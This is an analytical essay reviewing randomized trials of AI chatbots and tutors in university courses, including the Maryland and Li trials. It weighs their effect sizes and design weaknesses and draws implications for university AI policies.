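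The largest negative result comes from a University of Maryland trial in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors, reported in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026). The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would get a chatbot on their course site. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew its answers from materials the instructor selected.

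In a comparison of sections of the same course, access to the chatbot lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. The conference version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports a fall of 0.29 standard deviations across all courses, which was not significant at the 5% level. In the same-course comparison, recorded participation on the course site, such as quizzes, discussion posts and submitted assignments, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to university.

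Liu and colleagues suggest that the chatbot replaced activities that help students learn. Nearly three-quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. In a survey, chatbot users were also more likely than non-users in their class to say they asked their instructor fewer questions.

This explanation is unlikely because few students used the chatbot. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the whole effect came from the 15%, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 ÷ 0.15). That would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%, which a few questions to a chatbot can't plausibly do.

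Chance differences between instructors are a more plausible explanation. Some instructors mark more strictly or set more online quizzes than others, and random assignment reliably evens out these differences only when there are many instructors. This study had 30, and the comparison that produced the 0.37 included fewer. Instructors may also have changed their teaching once they had the chatbot. Homework scores did not rise, which is evidence against students using the chatbot to do their assignments.

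The trial is therefore good evidence that putting a chatbot on a course site doesn't automatically improve grades, and weak evidence that it lowers them. Maryland's provost, Jennifer King Rice, who co-wrote the paper, seems to agree. "We don't have clear findings from the study," she said in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026). The university has put off a wider release.

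### Should a tutor withhold the answer?

Maryland's chatbot had a tutor mode that guided students towards an answer instead of providing it, but only two instructors were using it at the end of term. One could argue that the university should have switched tutor mode on for everyone.

The clearest evidence that AI access can harm learning comes from Bastani and colleagues' experiment in Turkish secondary school mathematics classes, as described by Chen and colleagues. In the experiment, an ordinary chatbot improved pupils' practice work but led to lower scores once they had to work without it. A version that gave hints largely avoided this harm.

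University experiments give less support to withholding answers. Bassner and colleagues compared a hint-based programming tutor, unrestricted ChatGPT and no AI during a 90-minute exercise. Both AI groups scored higher on the exercise than the group without AI, but neither gained significantly more knowledge. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke randomly assigned 334 university students to prepare for an exam with only a textbook, with an AI tutor available throughout, or with the tutor available only after they had read on their own. Access to the tutor raised scores by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first.

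That last result surprised the researchers, but it makes sense because the students were revising and had no essay or problem set to hand in. The tutor could do little of their work for them, so making them wait took away help without preventing any copying. A restriction is more likely to be useful on marked homework, where a student can submit the chatbot's answer.

It is hard to stop a chatbot from giving students answers through instructions alone. Chen and colleagues told their chatbot not to give complete proof steps, but a student who kept demanding the answer got them anyway. Their other tool required students to submit a proof before it would comment. Once all students had access to both tools, each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with an exam score about three points lower, while use of the feedback tool showed no such association. Chen and colleagues recommend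 against using chatbots as tutors. This goes further than their evidence supports, because students chose how much to use each tool, and those who were struggling may have asked the chatbot more.

### Copying, checking and prior knowledge

*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* describes an experiment on what students did with GPT's answers. The researchers taught 318 university students either Python programming or game theory for up to about two hours, and gave a randomly chosen two-thirds of them access to GPT. All the students took the exam without it.

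The researchers then read the chats from the assignment and sorted students by their main way of working. Of the 212 students with access to the AI, 75 mostly copied its answers, and they did little or no better in the exam than students who had no AI. Those who tried the problem first, questioned the answer or corrected mistakes in it did better. Students who ignored the AI scored about the same as the group without it.

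The researchers didn't assign students to copy or check answers, so some of the difference reflects who the students were. Students with more prior knowledge were more likely to attempt a problem before asking, probably because it is hard to check an answer in a subject one doesn't understand. The paper's title overstates how much study behaviour explains. Study behaviour accounted for less than a fifth of the link between students' backgrounds and their exam scores in game theory, and about 30% in Python.

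Experiments provide better evidence that the type of use matters. They give learners the same tool and randomly steer some towards using it as a tutor, for example with written advice or a required sequence of prompts. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, including some outside universities. Steering raised later test scores in four. In one of the other two, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam results.

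### When instructors design the tool

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging trial. The researchers recruited instructors of 55 classes in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Each instructor proposed a use of AI suited to the course, such as a coach that asks questions, a role-play with a simulated client or a source of exam practice. The team then randomly chose which classes would use it straight away and which would wait a term.

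The researchers compared how much each class's scores on supervised, in-person exams had changed since earlier years, to account for some classes having always scored higher. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations more in the classes with AI than in those without it when the researchers analysed individual students (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59), and by 0.26 more when they analysed class averages (0.02 to 0.51).

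These results are much better evidence about learning than final grades, though the intervals are wide. Li and colleagues decided only after the trial had begun to leave out ten class-terms whose exams did not reliably exclude AI. That was sensible, but such decisions can shift a result that is only just significant. The instructors also knew which group they were in, and some may have taught more energetically because they were testing something they had designed.

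Li and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and Maryland's to instructors' freedom to design their own tools. They may be right, but the trials differed in several other ways. Li's team ran workshops and regular video meetings, helped instructors build their tools, and dropped two classes from the main analysis because the AI was never properly introduced, though analyses that included those classes gave similar results. Most of Maryland's classes might have been dropped by the same standard. Li's trial was also too small to show which of the 33 types of AI use worked.

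### Why the results differ

| Study | What students had | What the researchers measured | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | ChatGPT for up to 35 minutes | Test without AI a week later | +0.21 |
| Fischer and colleagues | AI tutor while revising | Exam after the session | +0.23 |
| Chen and colleagues | Chatbot and feedback tool between two exams | Next exam, without AI | No significant difference |
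| Li and colleagues | Tools designed by the instructor, for a term | Supervised exams | +0.26 to +0.32 |
| Liu and colleagues | Chatbot on the course site, for a term | Final course grades | −0.37 |

The results in the table are less contradictory than they look, because the only negative number is also the only one that doesn't come from an exam or test.

In short experiments, researchers also make sure that students put in the time. In a Harvard physics course, Kestin and colleagues found that students learned more from an AI tutor than from an active-learning class, but KQED reports that the "at-home" tutoring sessions were scheduled and supervised over Zoom. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that AI and human tutors produced equal gains on the GRE, an American test for graduate school admission, but there too, researchers had assigned students to be tutored. At Maryland, students could choose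 whether to open the chatbot, and most never did.

In ordinary coursework, students can use AI to finish early. Suppose a student who would have studied for ten hours learns 20% more per hour with a chatbot. If she still studies for ten hours, she learns as much as she would have in 12 hours without it. If she stops after eight, she learns as much as she would have in 9.6 hours without it, slightly less than if she had never used AI. Contractor and Reyes held study time almost constant, so they measured only the gain per hour. They warn that their result doesn't imply that widespread use of AI raises learning overall.

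### What this means for bans, permission and paid access

None of these experiments tests a university's AI policy. Contractor and Reyes randomly allowed or forbade AI, but only for 35 minutes and under supervision. If a university bans AI for take-home essays, some students may still hand in an essay written by a chatbot, and those who obey the ban lose a tool that might have helped them learn.

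The Middlebury result is evidence against banning AI on the grounds that any use of it prevents learning. It is much less informative about courses that exist to teach writing, because students who use ChatGPT once and write a decent essay a week later can still become worse writers if they delegate every essay to it for three years.

Open permission to use AI is riskier in a course than it was in the lab. Students in the lab earned lottery tickets for correct test answers as well as for good essays, so they had a reason to learn the material. If a course awards all its marks for take-home essays, a student who cares mainly about her grade has a strong incentive to let a chatbot write them. Permission should therefore do less harm where much of the grade depends on work done without AI.

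Most students in the two large trials could already use ChatGPT on their own, so the trials tested the effect of adding another tool rather than of getting AI for the first time. A university may still want a licence for privacy or fairness. But if it wants better exam results, it would do well to spend money on helping instructors design the tools, as Li's team did.

The closest thing to a test of a course rule on AI took place at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where the economist Christian Rojas taught two sections of the same course, according to the university's *One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same*. He encouraged the 29 students in one section to use AI, with guidance and compulsory disclosure, and barred the 28 in the other from using it. Both sections sat paper exams without AI, and their scores did not differ measurably. The students encouraged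 to use AI reported spending less time on homework and exam preparation.

Comparing two sections can't establish that students learn as much in less time with AI. Rojas did not assign AI access at random. He gave it to the afternoon section because afternoon sections usually do slightly worse. With so few students, the margin of error is also about half a standard deviation either way, so the comparison could have missed an effect as large as any in the table above.

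A trial registered as *The Impact of Customized AI Tutoring on Group Learning* was due to run from January to May 2026. It allows some students to use an AI tool in practice sessions, bars others from using it, and then gives everyone a quiz without aids. This will test a rule for supervised practice, which is easier to enforce than a rule for homework. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned AI rules across many courses.

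Universities can also change what students gain by delegating work to AI. *What's Old Is New* (2026) reports that, in a ten-week probability course, students learned more if the homework they handed in didn't count towards their grade. Course staff instead graded these students on their performance in small-group tutorials. The other students had their homework graded and were only advised not to use AI. Both groups sat the same in-class exams. Students in the second group could skip their weekly sections, so part of the benefit may have come from the first group's extra hours of study rather than from removing the reason to copy.
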